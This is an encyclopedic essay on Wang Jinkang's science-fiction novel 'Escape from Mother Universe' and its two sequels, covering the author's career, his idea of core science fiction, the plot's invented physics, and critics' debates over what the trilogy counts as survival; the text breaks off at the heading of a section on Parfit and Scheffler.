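# Wang Jinkang's novel "Escape from Mother Universe" and the ethics of species survival

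## The author, the novel and its two sequels

*Escape from Mother Universe* (逃出母宇宙) is a science-fiction novel by the Chinese writer Wang Jinkang, published in 2013 by Sichuan Science and Technology Press. In the novel, space begins to contract, and humanity has to find a way to survive a disaster that affects the whole universe. Wang wrote two sequels, *Heavenly Father, Earthly Mother* (天父地母, 2016) and *Cosmic Crystal Egg* (宇宙晶卵, 2019). The three novels form the Alive trilogy (活着三部曲), which is about what people may do, and what they might have to give up, so that some of them survive.

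### An engineer who began at forty-four

Wang came to fiction late. He was born in 1948 in Zhenping County, in the central province of Henan. As a schoolboy he hoped to become a theoretical physicist, but he finished school in 1966, the year the Cultural Revolution began. Zhao Haihong's *王晋康* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Wang spent three years in a farming commune, then made wooden casting patterns at an iron mine and worked in a diesel-engine factory. He entered Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1978, after the national entrance examination resumed. From 1982 he worked for an oil-machinery manufacturer, where he became a senior engineer and a specialist in heavy-vehicle chassis.

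As a student, Wang had written about a dozen realistic short stories but published none. He started writing again because his ten-year-old son liked science fiction and wanted to hear some. When the boy praised one of the stories Wang made up for him, Wang wrote it down and sent it to *Science Fiction World*, then China's only science-fiction magazine. The magazine published it in May 1993 as "Adam's Regression" (亚当回归).

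In that first story, an astronaut comes home after two centuries to find that people with computer chips in their brains have replaced his own kind. He accepts an implant so that he can fight them from within, but once he has it, he sees that his resistance was absurd, like that of the last two monkeys to refuse fire. Two years later, in "A Song for Life" (生命之歌), Wang gave a robot the will to survive. A woman who loves the robot as a little brother picks up a gun to kill him and win the old humanity some time. Zhao reads the two stories as opposite answers to the question of how human beings should meet the successors about to displace them. Wang was still working on that question when he wrote the trilogy twenty years later.

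Xu Yanli (2022) reports in *科学 理性 哲学* that critics commonly group Wang with Liu Cixin, Han Song and He Xi as the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese science fiction. Liu, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, is by far the best known of them abroad. By Xu's count, Wang published 91 stories and novellas in magazines over 26 years. From 2003 he wrote mainly novels, and *Cosmic Crystal Egg* was the last before he stopped writing.

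### Dates, titles and translations

Some sources date *Escape from Mother Universe* to 2014, but scholars cite a 2013 edition, and Zhang Taiqi (2021), in *历史的“过去”与科幻的“未来”*, counts six years from the first volume in 2013 to the last in October 2019. The book probably carries a 2013 imprint but reached most of its readers in 2014; the newspaper review that Zhang cites, by Jiang Xiaoyuan and Liu Bing, came out on 4 April 2014. *Cosmic Crystal Egg* also ran in *People's Literature*, a leading literary journal that had never before printed a science-fiction novel in its seventy years.

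The novels' English titles vary because scholars have made them up as needed. The English abstract of Zhang's article uses *Escape from the Mother's Universe*, *Mother Earth and Father Sky* and *The Crystal Egg of the Universe*. Li Xiang, in *Bridging the gap between science and the humanities*, uses *Escape from the Mother Universe*, *Heavenly Father and Earthly Mother* and *Cosmic Crystal Egg*.

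None of the three novels seems to have been translated into English. Asked in a 2024 interview for Locus' *Spotlight on* what foreign readers could find, Wang said that many of his shorter works had been translated but few of his novels. He named *Pathological* in English and *Ant Life* in German, and mentioned Japanese and Italian translations in progress, but did not bring up the trilogy. He added that foreign publishers mostly lead this work and that he has little information about it. SF Encyclopedia's *Wang Jinkang* calls him "arguably the most overlooked figure in the genre in China", and its selection of his books stops in 2011, two years before *Escape from Mother Universe*. Readers who don't know Chinese therefore depend on Chinese critics even for the plot.

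### The story and its people

Guo Yan (2022), in *中国式伦理价值观与科幻叙事*, treats the first novel as a disaster story in which the sky falls. Once scientists have established that space is contracting, almost everything the characters do is aimed at getting people out of their universe. A private foundation, Leziyou (乐之友), leads the effort, with governments and the United Nations in a weaker role. Its principle is to set off first and look for the road afterwards. Liu Cixin, commenting on the novel in the newspaper feature that also carried Wang's *以润物细无声方式浇灌科学之树* (2023), particularly admired how the characters uncover the catastrophe in stages, with each new hope giving way to a deeper despair. In most novels about the end of the world, he said, the catastrophe stands in front of humanity like a wall, with everything about it clear.

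Five people matter most, and the descriptions here follow Guo:

- Chu Tianle (楚天乐) is a scientific genius whose whole faith is in reason, and the other characters' efforts largely go to support his work.
- Yu Leshui (鱼乐水), a young journalist, marries him, helps to found Leziyou and becomes its moral centre.
- Ji Renrui (姬人锐) is a rising official who leaves politics to organise Leziyou, and whose colleagues nickname him "God's whip" for the way he drives them.
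- Ma Shiqi (马士奇), ill and disabled, lives in retirement in the hills and helps Chu Tianle with his work.
- Chu Guifu (褚贵福) is a property tycoon of peasant origin who pays for the artificial eggs with human DNA that a ship carries to another planet.

Chu Tianle and Chu Guifu are not related. Their surnames are two different characters that happen to look the same in the Latin alphabet. (Guo writes the tycoon's given name as Fugui, 富贵; Zhang has Guifu.)

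Although the novel is full of physics, Wang gives a great deal of room to characters who are not physicists. Guo finds more pages on Yu Leshui than on her husband, and considers Ji Renrui essential to moving the plot forward. Ji sees early that society will stop fighting over resources and put its effort into research, and he shows how well he understands people by defusing a planned mass suicide in a Chinese county town. Guo sees in these characters the mood of China in the 1980s, when the market economy was new and energetic people felt they could get things done.

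The sequels follow the human eggs. Their descendants, the G people, grow up with natural science but without ethics, religion or the arts, because Chu Guifu deleted these from the ship's records to speed their progress. They return to Earth and kill everyone on it except Chu Guifu's great-granddaughter, Chu Wenji (褚文姬), who sets about civilising them. When human ships that had left earlier return, the two peoples cannot trust each other, and the humans set out again for the "cosmic crystal egg", the centre of three-dimensional space. The trilogy ends there with the birth of a new universe. Zhang sees a progression from science in the first book to religion in the second and philosophy in the third.

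### From one life to a whole species

The trilogy takes its name from *To Live* (活着), a novel by Yu Hua, one of China's best-known literary authors. The people in Yu Hua's novel hold on to life through the miseries of twentieth-century China. The trilogy's Chinese title uses the same two Chinese characters, and according to Zhang, Wang meant it as a tribute.

Zhao describes an earlier short story by Wang, also called "To Live", about a boy named Lele who has a fatal inherited illness and has lost the will to live. His adoptive father restores it, partly by teaching him to watch the stars. Light from distant galaxies normally shifts towards red because they are moving away, but Lele notices a shift towards blue, a sign that the universe has begun to shrink. The universe now seems to be dying as well as the boy, and nobody can escape. The change turns out to be brief, and life goes on as before,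 except that the experience has changed people. Xu notes that Wang often built his longer works out of shorter ones, and this story looks very much like the starting point for *Escape from Mother Universe*. The important difference is that the threat in the novel is real enough to force decisions.

Those decisions concern a group, whereas Yu Hua, as Xu puts it, is interested in a single life and a fate that the person living it cannot control. For Wang, Xu writes, "living" belongs to the group and to the future. This raises questions about whether moving to a new planet would secure survival at all, how the descendants would live there, and what would happen if, after an immense stretch of time, they went to war with the world they came from. No individual could face the last question, because it arises only for a group that outlasts all its members.

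Wang had been thinking about groups and individuals for years before the trilogy. In *The Cross* (十字, 2009), a secret society of scientists wants to let weakened viruses circulate so that diseases and their human hosts can adapt to each other. One member, a woman devoted to the children of an orphanage, deliberately infects them with a weakened smallpox. Her act follows the principle that, in Wang's words, God cares for the group and not for the individual. Zhao observes that Wang puts the species' right to survive above that of any one person, and that this clashes with what most civilised societies believe. The trilogy's characters are also willing to sacrifice a great deal.

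Other parts of the trilogy have forerunners too. In the novella "Seeds of Mercury" (水星播种, 2002), a disabled billionaire pays to plant artificial metallic life on Mercury and has himself frozen there, waking every ten million years to guide it. The creatures eventually worship him and destroy him out of excessive piety. The trilogy's Chu Guifu is much like him, a rich man who watches over a new people between long sleeps and ends up as their god.

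Wang's characters face what philosophers call an existential risk. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. The definition excludes catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover, even global ones such as a world war fought with conventional weapons.

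Bostrom's wording can include humanity's successors because it refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth. The institute he later founded at Oxford stated explicitly that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*, in a passage that the Alignment Forum's *existential risk* entry reproduces. This matters for the trilogy because humanity's heirs hatch from eggs and then kill nearly everyone who was not born that way.

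### Core science fiction

In the essay *漫谈核心科幻* (roughly "Remarks on core science fiction", 2011), two years before the novel appeared, Wang explained what sort of book he was trying to write. Science fiction is hard to define because it shades into fantasy, detective stories and literary fiction, so he treats it as what mathematicians call a fuzzy set, to which things can belong more or less. He calls works with a degree of membership above roughly 0.8 core science fiction (核心科幻).

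He says they have three features. Their beauty comes from science itself, which makes nature a kind of hidden author. The writer treats impossible events in a rational, scientific spirit. And the book uses means that other fiction lacks, such as an original scientific idea, complete freedom in choosing time and place, and humanity as a whole as the protagonist. When humanity is the protagonist, a story about survival is almost inevitably about the survival of the species.

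Wang puts most weight on the central idea, which should be new, self-consistent and necessary to the story. He illustrates the need for necessity with two stories by He Hongwei, who publishes as He Xi. In one, a girl loves two men "at the same time" in the way that a computer divides its time between users, and the plot would not work without this idea. The other turns on a mathematician's theory, but any theory would have done as well, so Wang leaves it outside the core. The contraction of space in *Escape from Mother Universe* easily meets this requirement, since without it nobody in the novel would have any reason to build a ship. Ideally, Wang adds, present-day science should also be unable to refute the idea, even if no one can confirm it, though he concedes that this is a lot to ask of a novelist.

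The category partly overlaps with what English-speaking readers call hard science fiction. Wang includes *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, a novel about monks after a nuclear war, but leaves out *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Slaughterhouse-Five* and most of Han Song's work. He insists that he is not ranking individual books. He worries that the genre would merge into neighbouring genres without some core works to give it structure, and he saw younger Chinese writers moving towards stories of magic with superficial scientific elements. Wang repeated the argument in 2023 with few changes.

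In a 2016 interview quoted by Zhang, Wang said that he looks at the future from the past, that writers of Liu Cixin's age look at it from the present, and that the youngest almost look at it from the future. Liu took up this remark when he discussed *Escape from Mother Universe*, and connected it with the book's Chinese flavour. A recurring figure in the novel is the man of Qi, who is mocked in an old Chinese fable for worrying that the sky would fall. Wang treats his worry as reasonable.

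Zhang is less sure that the past is a good basis for imagining the future. He finds that Wang's future society never gets beyond Wang's own historical experience. His example is Leziyou, a private body that takes charge while governments fade into the background, an arrangement that fits the market thinking that spread through China from the 1990s.

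## The shrinking of space and the attempts to escape it

### The discovery and the forecast

The discovery that space has suddenly started to shrink (空间暴缩) is named after Chu Tianle and Ma Shiqi. Guo calls it the "Chu-Ma-Green discovery" (楚马格林发现), which also credits a third person, presumably a foreigner, whom Guo does not identify.

Guo does not describe the measurements that convince everyone, but they probably include the blueshift that Lele notices in Wang's earlier story "To Live". Shrinking space would squeeze the light that crosses it into shorter, bluer waves. A few nearby galaxies are blueshifted because they are moving towards ours, but blueshifts in every direction would be much harder to explain that way.

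A forecast of heat drives the plot. According to Liu Weiping's (2021) summary in *惊奇·忧思·法自然* ("Wonder, Worry, Natural Laws"), the contraction will draw the Earth and the Sun closer together, and the change in sunlight will turn the Earth into a "hot hell".

The scale of the effect can be estimated with a rough calculation, which comes from neither the novel nor its critics. If the distance between the Earth and the Sun fell by 10% and nothing else changed, sunlight would become about 23% more intense, because its intensity depends on the inverse square of the distance (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). A planet settles at the temperature at which it gives off as much heat as it absorbs, and the heat it gives off grows with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth's temperature would therefore rise by a factor of only the fourth root of 1.23, or about 5%, from about 255 K to 269 K (−18 °C to −4 °C).

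Those figures leave out the greenhouse effect, which keeps the real surface about 33 degrees warmer. If that effect stayed the same, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to 29 °C, and in practice the extra water vapour would trap still more heat. That would be a catastrophe, though perhaps not yet a hot hell. If the distance halved, the equilibrium temperature alone would reach about 88 °C.

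The calculation also assumes that the length of a kilometre stays fixed. If people, planets, atoms and measuring rods shrank at the same rate as the distances between them, the measured distance from the Earth to the Sun would not change. Neither Liu Weiping nor Guo nor Zhang explains which version Wang chose. The forecast of heat makes sense only if bodies and instruments keep their size, or at least shrink much less than the distances do. In the real universe, expansion carries distant galaxies apart but does not expand the Solar System, because gravity holds it together. Wang's contraction would have to be strong enough to move planets without crushing atoms.

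### The founding of Leziyou

Liu Weiping writes that Chu Tianle, Yu Leshui, Ji Renrui and others respond to the forecast by setting up Leziyou to bring together the cleverest people in the world and push through emergency technologies. Ji, who has given up politics for Leziyou, is not a scientist. His job is to get researchers, officials and donors to work toward the same goal.

Guo mentions two more helpers. He Guoji (贺国基), a senior official, puts substantial government resources behind Chu Tianle and Ma Shiqi and promotes spaceflight. Kang Buming (康不名), a science-fiction writer, helps the scientists think more freely. He may be Wang Jinkang's joke at his own expense, since the surname Kang is the last character of Wang's name and "Buming" can mean "not famous".

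Guo observes that shipbuilding on this scale takes enormous capital, and connects this with the presence of the tycoon Chu Guifu in the story. Liu Weiping puts Chu's contribution to the human eggs alone at 20 billion, without naming a currency.

### Annihilating the vacuum

The technology Leziyou needs comes from what Guo calls the three-state vacuum theory (三态真空理论), developed by Chu Tianle and his colleagues. The theory seems to be that empty space, like water, can exist in more than one state. The characters find a way to turn ordinary vacuum into a second-order vacuum, a process Liu Weiping describes as annihilating the ordinary vacuum and Guo describes as exciting it. A ship called the *Noah* eventually produces a third-order vacuum, which turns the people on board into a godlike collective being.

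Liu Weiping particularly admires the scene of an annihilation experiment. The team destroys a patch of space, and a hollow sphere seven storeys high appears, its wall as hard and clear as diamond and as strong as carbon fibre. A few experimenters fail to get away in time, and the process flattens their bodies, enlarges them several times over and leaves them stuck to the smooth wall. The setting sun is level with a gap in the sphere, and the mirrored surface multiplies the sun, the helicopters and the human figures into thousands of golden images, like a giant kaleidoscope.

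Liu Weiping considers the scene magnificent, an example of the wonder Wang creates with invented technology. It is also an industrial accident that kills several people, and Wang puts the bodies and the sunset on the same wall. The deaths also bear on whether bodies shrink, because they show that matter in Wang's universe can be affected by what happens to the space around it. But the scene does not settle that question, because a sudden annihilation is very different from a general contraction.

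Physicists have considered whether the vacuum could change into a more stable state. In their theories, a bubble of the new vacuum would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Wang's sphere, by contrast, stays where it is, and people can go and look at it.

Wang never presented any of this as real. In the afterword to *Cosmic Crystal Egg*, which Liu Weiping quotes, he says that the three-state vacuum, the second-order vacuum and "space-slip" spaceflight (空间滑移式航天技术), among other things in the book, are "science-fictional ideas and not scientific knowledge". He does not mention the contraction of space, but his list is open-ended, and nobody has observed such a contraction.

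The disclaimer is useful because Wang also wants readers to learn from his sort of fiction. In the popular-science newspaper 科普时报 (2023), he restated his idea of core science fiction, writing that such works contain "basically correct" scientific knowledge, which readers take in without noticing. Without a disclaimer, they could take in the second-order vacuum along with the rest and not learn that it doesn't exist. Xu reports that Wang often consulted leading scientists about a concept to avoid elementary mistakes, so the inventions don't come from carelessness.

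Liu Weiping thinks readers will happily accept such inventions if they are consistent and drive the story, and that a novelist who kept to textbook science would lose the genre's appeal. Liu also notes that in "Seeds of Mercury", Wang describes the breeding of artificial life in vivid detail but skips the step at which it comes alive. Wang treats the annihilation experiment similarly, at least in Liu's retelling, describing the wall of the sphere at length without explaining why destroying space should leave a wall.

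### Ships, shelters and the sharp pulse

The characters use the second-order vacuum both to travel and to hide. For travel, they use it in wormhole ships, which go faster than light. In physics, a wormhole is a hypothetical tunnel between distant regions of space. Guo places the novel's faster-than-light flight outside relativity, under which nothing can travel through space faster than light. Wang's own phrase "space-slip" suggests instead that space moves and takes the ship with it. Relativity does not limit how fast space can expand, and very distant galaxies recede from the Earth faster than light.

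Liu Weiping credits the ships with a hundred million times the speed of light, enough for a voyage around the universe, while Zhang speaks of "hundred-million-Mach" ships. Wang probably uses "Mach" to mean multiples of the speed of light. If it had its usual meaning, the speed of sound in air, the ships would travel at only about 113 times the speed of light and need some 800 million years to cross the observable universe, which is about 93 billion light years wide. At Liu Weiping's figure, the crossing takes about 930 years.

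In the second novel, Zhang describes a serious defect in wormhole flight. The G people spend one day in flight and come out a hundred thousand years in the past, because they cannot control the probabilities that govern second-order space and time. This explains how the descendants of the human eggs, who need about a hundred thousand years to develop a civilisation, can arrive at the Earth only 130 years after Chu Guifu left it with the eggs.

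Speed alone cannot solve the original problem, because if space is shrinking everywhere, even the fastest ship only reaches another shrinking region. An ordinary bunker does not help either, because it occupies the same shrinking space. The characters instead make separate spaces by forming "baby universes" (婴儿宇宙) out of second-order vacuum, and shelter inside them. The title is fairly literal, since they leave the mother universe for a small one they have made from it.

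By this time, the threat has changed. Guo writes that the shelters are meant to protect people from a sharp pulse (尖脉冲) caused by a sudden expansion of space (暴涨), the reverse of the contraction that began the story. This is probably not a mistake, because Zhang also refers to a "solitary wave" of expansion (暴涨孤立波), a single hump that travels without spreading out. According to Guo, Chu Tianle dies in the first novel as the pulse is about to destroy his mind, so the characters must learn of the expansion before that book ends. The change fits Liu Cixin's description of a catastrophe that the characters uncover in stages.

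Earth apparently never becomes a hot hell, because people are still living there when the G people attack. The damage comes from the pulse, which gets through the walls of the baby universes and causes what Guo calls a "brain quake" (脑震). Human intelligence drops sharply, and people on Earth eventually fall back into ignorance. Guo does not explain why a disturbance of space should harm thinking but not the rest of the body. The plot device is still horribly effective, because the people who might have solved the next problem are no longer clever enough to do so.

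Leziyou's efforts in the first novel therefore partly fail. Some people and human eggs leave the Earth, but the shelters do not protect those who stay.

### Which events belong to which novel

Critics usually discuss the trilogy as one story. Guo, for instance, moves from the three-state vacuum theory to the killing of humanity within a few lines, without saying where one book ends and the next begins. Elsewhere, however, critics assign most of the main events to a specific volume.

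| Event | Novel | Critic who places it there |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast of heat, the founding of Leziyou and the annihilation experiment | *Escape from Mother Universe* | Liu Weiping |
| The sending of the human eggs | *Escape from Mother Universe* | Zhang |
| The death of Chu Tianle | *Escape from Mother Universe* | Guo |
| The fall of people on Earth into ignorance | *Heavenly Father, Earthly Mother* | Guo |
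| The G people's attack on the Earth | *Heavenly Father, Earthly Mother* | Guo and Zhang |
| The exploration of the centre of three-dimensional space | *Cosmic Crystal Egg* | Zhang |

Liu Weiping lists the eggs among the technologies of the first novel but describes their development and journey under the second, where Wang may well have returned to the launch. The second novel also has a better shelter, a "god-level bubble" in which, Guo reports, the character Jin Yifei (靳逸飞) brings Leziyou through the disaster. A small group thus keeps its civilisation going while everyone else loses it, until the G people arrive.

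### Who leads the escape

Guo takes Leziyou's habit of setting off before it knows the way as an example of Confucian practical reason, a way of thinking that values effective action in this world. Guo supports this with a line from the *Analects* in which Confucius says that a good man first does what he means to say and speaks afterwards (先行其言而后从之). The line fits the point only loosely, because Confucius is warning against talking before acting, not telling people to act before they know what to do.

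Guo's other phrases for the characters suit them better. One describes a person who keeps trying to do what he knows is impossible. Another describes a person who worries before the rest of the world does, which could fit Ji Renrui, who sees early how the disaster will change society. Guo also sees in the characters some of the enterprising spirit of the Chinese revolution before 1949, so the reading is not purely Confucian.

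The plot partly supports Leziyou's approach. The first forecast was incomplete, and a foundation that had waited for a finished plan might have prepared for heat and then been hit by the pulse. Leziyou at least had a technology it could turn into shelters, even if they were not good enough. But moving fast also harmed the experimenters on the wall of the sphere.

People in the novel annihilate a patch of space to see what happens, but Wang does not recommend improvising about everything. In a passage that Liu Weiping quotes from the novel, he describes the biosphere as a network so complicated that no species in it is wholly useful or wholly harmful. He says the safe course is to leave things as they were as far as possible, because evolution has succeeded that way at least once.

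Zhang is more interested in who is in charge. A disaster on this scale pulls people out of their routines, and he thinks it forces readers to reimagine society. He therefore regrets that Wang fell back on the market thinking of the 1990s and put a private body ahead of governments.

Ji Renrui's career supports Zhang's reading. In the early 1990s, many Chinese officials left their posts for private business, which people called "going into the sea" (下海). Ji also leaves his post, but he goes into science. In the Confucian tradition, a man with his gifts would usually be expected to serve through his office, but Ji gets more done by resigning. Guo's reading explains the energy of these characters, but not why they need a private foundation.

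The word "market" fits less well, because Leziyou's purpose is survival. Chu Guifu puts his money into leaving descendants after the sky falls, and Guo reports that his fortune is gone by old age. The state is also less feeble than Zhang's summary implies, since He Guoji provides official resources and Ji learned how to manage people in government. Leziyou looks more like a very large charity with government connections than a company. Zhang's complaint about the balance of power would still apply, because the officials in the story help with Leziyou's plans but let it lead.

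## What the novel counts as survival

Leziyou states its purpose in four Chinese characters, 活着、留种 ("stay alive, leave seed"). The second half is a farmer's expression for saving part of a harvest for the next sowing, even if the family could eat it now.

The motto could refer to at least three things: the people alive when the disaster comes; the human lineage, which continues as long as humans have descendants; or human culture, meaning the knowledge, arts and moral ideas that each generation teaches the next. Normally nobody has to choose between these, because people have children and bring them up. In the trilogy, the characters send artificial eggs to another planet, so one of the three could survive without the others.

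### Qi County

Ji Renrui's handling of the mass suicide in Qi County (杞县) is the novel's clearest rescue of living people. The county is in Henan, Wang's home province, and shares its name with the ancient state in the fable of the man who feared the sky would fall.

The fable comes from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic. A man of Qi worries so much about the sky collapsing that he can't eat or sleep. A friend explains that the sky is only air, and the man cheers up. Chinese speakers still say "the man of Qi worries about the sky" (杞人忧天) of someone with a groundless fear. In a modern retelling in Samovar (2026), the nobles of Qi find a returned traveller's talk absurd, while he is too anxious to eat.

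The story in the *Liezi* leaves more doubt than the proverb does about whether the sky could fall. Another thinker in the story objects that heaven and earth are things, and things eventually break down. Liezi answers that nobody can know, so worrying is pointless. In Wang's novel scientists do know, so the people who gather in Qi County to die have much better grounds for despair than the man in the fable.

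Guo, who discusses the episode as part of the first novel, reports that they come from China and abroad and that Ji resolves the matter calmly. Guo does not say how he does it or whether anyone dies. The episode suggests that the lives of people who may soon die anyway still matter. A movement interested only in descendants could have let them die, although it would have had practical reasons to prevent a panic.

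### Chu Tianle and Yu Leshui

Chu Tianle gives up his own life in stages. According to Guo, he has his head removed so that his brain can fly as one with a spacecraft, the *Yanshao* (雁哨号), named after the "goose sentry" that keeps watch while the flock sleeps. When the sharp pulse is about to destroy his mind, he steers the ship into the Sun to protect the Earth. Guo does not explain the danger, but presumably such a powerful ship could do a lot of damage if the mind controlling it were destroyed.

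Guo reads this death as a sacrifice to science by a man whose faith in reason lets him give up even his ties to his parents and wife. That may be right about his character, but Guo also reports that he dies to protect the Earth, where people still live. Wang had used a similar ending before. In his novella "Lagrange Graveyard" (拉格朗日墓场), as Xu describes it, the hero flies into the Sun with a load of nuclear bombs. Xu counts this as a victory for reason too.

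It is unclear whether Chu Tianle dies in the first novel or the second. Guo introduces the passage with the first novel's title and continues without a break to the plunge into the Sun, which seems to place his death in that novel. But according to a June 2017 newspaper summary, printed with Wang's speech accepting a prize for the second novel, the expansion of space that Chu Tianle predicted arrives ahead of time in the second novel. If he dies just before the pulse reaches him, his death is probably in the second novel too.

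Yu Leshui supports emigration from the Earth and works to bring it about, but she refuses to go and is eventually buried in the place she has watched over. She also writes a chronicle of the struggle to stay alive, *百年拾贝* (roughly "A Hundred Years of Gathering Shells"). Guo does not say in which volume she refuses to leave. The chronicle's title suggests that she lives to a great age, so it could be either of the first two novels.

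Guo sees her as a symbol of the homesickness that people from Earth will always feel. Neither half of the motto explains her decision. Staying behind is unlikely to lengthen her life, and it does nothing for the emigrants' descendants. She evidently thinks that others should have the chance to leave, but that her own attachment to one place is reason enough for her to stay.

### The eggs on Planet G

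Chu Guifu's project is almost entirely about lineage, since the human eggs cannot save anyone already living. He travels with the eggs. Guo describes him as a former gangster who has made his money respectable, with a peasant's cunning and a speculator's eye, but also compassion. Twice he wakes from frozen sleep and chooses to return to it so he can keep guarding the people who hatched.

Guo also calls the planet Xirang (息壤), the name of a self-growing soil in Chinese mythology that a hero stole to hold back a great flood. The name fits, because the people who hatch on Planet G survive and multiply. Liu Weiping writes that about a hundred thousand years later, when science is just beginning there, a woman scientist named Ni'er (妮儿) finds Chu Guifu in his ship and takes him for God. Her people then use the ship's library to cover several thousand years of development in about a century.

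The G people's religion has grown up around Chu Guifu by accident, and Zhang explains the jokes in it. Generations of interpreters have puzzled over the characters 白勺 in the title of the holy book, *亚斯白勺书*. They are a child's clumsy writing of 的, a common character that works like an English apostrophe-s. The name of the creator god, Chaodan Tianye (朝丹天耶), is a garbled version of Chu Guifu swearing at heaven. Zhang suspects a satire on the Cultural Revolution, when everyone had to recite quotations. Guo adds that the church insists on monogamy, although its god had kept several women.

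The comedy matters to the question of survival because the people of Planet G acquired a religion even though nobody had sent one with the eggs. A lineage apparently can't continue without some culture, so whoever sends the eggs can only influence which culture it will be.

### What Chu Guifu removed

Critics disagree about what Chu Guifu does to the library. Zhang says he deletes the humanities outright, including ethics, so that the G people will develop fast enough to escape the cosmic disaster. Liu Weiping, who quotes the second novel, describes a narrower deletion. In this account, Chu is half-literate and thinks religion unimportant, so he deletes all of it. He only moves psychology, logic and aesthetics down the list, because he thinks hungry people don't need them and wouldn't be in the mood for them. He puts science, technology and military studies first.

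Liu Weiping's version is better supported because part of it quotes the novel, but it does not mention ethics, the subject of most interest here. He very likely deleted religion and demoted at least three other subjects.

The difference affects who is to blame. If the G people never had any books about other minds or about right and wrong, Chu Guifu deprived them of something they could not easily replace. If some of the books were there all along, later generations share the fault for not opening them. They had plenty of time, since Liu Weiping puts the attack on Earth several thousand years after Ni'er. The newspaper summary suggests that the planet's harsh natural conditions also caused the lack of moral restraint.

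In a preface that Zhang quotes, the writer Han Song finds two ideas in the second novel: science decides whether humanity can get through a crisis, and science needs philosophy and religion to reflect on it and perhaps even to lead it. But the absence of the humanities is a bit weak as an explanation of mass killing, since Germany had plenty of philosophy, music and religion in 1933. The story fits better with a more modest claim, that people who learn only what is useful may come to treat other people as useful or useless.

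### The killing

In Zhang's account, the G people set out for the Earth to take Chu Guifu's body home, not to conquer it. The defect in wormhole flight strands them in the past with no way back to their own planet, so they decide to exterminate the people of the Earth and live there. The expansion of space has left their victims unable to resist. Most die at once, and the G people hunt down the rest until only Chu Wenji is left.

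The G people's victims are their distant cousins rather than their ancestors, though the newspaper summary uses the word "ancestors" in quotation marks. The eggs had already left the Earth, so the G people can kill everyone on it without endangering their own origins.

The motto "stay alive, leave seed" does not seem to forbid this. The G people are stranded, and they want to live and to give their children somewhere to live. Chu Guifu could have described his own project in much the same way. If survival only requires that descendants of humans keep having children, humanity has survived the massacre. Most readers will find that conclusion unacceptable, so the motto must either mean more than continuing a lineage or leave out something important.

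### Chu Wenji and her pupils

Chu Wenji plans to take revenge and expects to die doing it. Through a series of accidents that Guo does not describe, she instead becomes the killers' teacher and eventually the "earthly mother" of the title.

The G people already have everything technology can provide. They live on an energy mixture, use servo machines and keep a class of "worker bees" as slaves. Chu Wenji's world offers them good food, elegant clothes, literature and art, and more understanding between people. Guo writes that the encounter splits their souls, because they begin to wonder how an intelligent being ought to spend its life. Zhang adds that Chu Wenji teaches them human history. The G people gradually take up something like the life of the people they killed. Guo concludes that Earth's civilisation continues through them.

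Wang told Locus that his grandson, when he had barely learned to talk, saw a cow slaughtered and cried, repeating "knife, kill, pitiful". For Wang, this confirmed the old Chinese saying that human nature is good at its core. If he is right, Chu Wenji only needs to bring out the goodness the G people were born with. But Liu Weiping notes that in another novel, *与吾同在* (roughly "Be with Me"), Wang argues that people should keep some of their "wolf nature", even if this leads to wars, so that they won't be lambs when aliens invade.

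Zhang does not think the teaching succeeds. When the human ships come back, the G people bow to the ground and admit their guilt but stay wary, while the returning humans have killings to avenge. Zhang argues that Wang cannot resolve this conflict and so avoids it by sending the humans off again, with Chu Wenji pointing them towards the cosmic crystal egg.

Zhang traces the failure to a 1980s idea of "human nature" (人性). Chinese intellectuals of that decade condemned the Cultural Revolution as inhuman and hoped to build a new era on love and beauty. Chu Wenji, whom Wang describes as extremely beautiful, elegant and noble, embodies that hope. Zhang objects that calling the past inhuman does not help anyone understand it from the inside, and that appealing to a humanity both sides share does not settle what one side has done to the other.

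The second half of this objection is stronger than the first, and it doesn't depend on a theory about the 1980s. Chu Wenji changes what the G people enjoy and how they behave, but neither Zhang nor Guo mentions a trial, a division of territory or any guarantee that the killing won't happen again. The G people know what they would deserve, and without these measures the returning humans would have reason to be wary even of well-educated neighbours.

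In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, the universe is a "dark forest" in which every civilisation is an armed hunter and morality has no place. Wang's G people act like those hunters when they arrive, but Zhang says Wang still tries to join the two civilisations through their common humanity.

### God and the group

Wang had already defended the sacrifice of individuals in *The Cross*. Mei Yin (梅茵), who infects the orphans with weakened smallpox, follows a principle of "low-intensity arson", which leaves viruses some room to live. Liu Weiping quotes Wang as saying that God cares only for the group and that "this is precisely where God's great love lies". Liu Weiping admits that this is cruel to the person who falls ill but thinks it benefits humanity as a whole.

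Shi Mingwei (2021), in *基于“生态平衡”的灾疫预言* ("Prophecies of disaster and disease based on 'ecological balance'"), finds in Wang's epidemic stories a view of history and ecology on a larger scale than individual lives. This view has an ugly side, which Wang did not hide. Xu describes a forerunner of *The Cross*, the novella "Death's Grand Prize" (死亡大奖), in which a man tries to kill people who carry genes for fatal diseases to stop them from passing those genes on. Xu senses some veiled sympathy for this man in the story. Another of these works, "Balance of Life and Death" (生死平衡), led some readers to accuse Wang of fascism, and he argued back fiercely.

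In the trilogy, Chu Tianle chooses his own death, but the children Mei Yin infects have no choice. A person can admire his sacrifice without accepting that anyone may sacrifice others without their consent. The massacre on Earth also shows how little protection the principle of caring only for the group gives, since a God who held it might see an Earth full of thriving G people and find nothing missing.

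### A motto for people who don't want children

Guo reports a different complaint, that the motto is crude. It also seems dated and narrow to readers who do not want to marry or have children, as though the purpose of a life were to continue the family line.

Guo concedes that the complaint has some merit but blames it mostly on young readers' distance from traditional Chinese ethics. Guo argues that they have too little experience of history and are too absorbed in material things and their own lives to notice how capital and technical reason distort people. This explains why someone might dislike the motto, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and a woman who doesn't want children may know a great deal about history.

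Guo makes a better case elsewhere in the article. The people in the trilogy prepare large stocks of genetic material to carry life beyond the disaster. This very advanced project follows the same rule as a farmer saving grain. Although the rule looks narrow when a family applies it to a daughter, it looks more sensible when there may be no next generation anywhere.

A species also does not need every member to have children. In the novel, for example, Yu Leshui and Chu Tianle have a sexless marriage. They agreed that Yu could leave if it made her unhappy, and she never does. Guo does not say whether they become parents in some other way, but Yu is the moral centre of Leziyou, and nobody there seems to think less of her for her marriage.

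### Parfit and Scheffler

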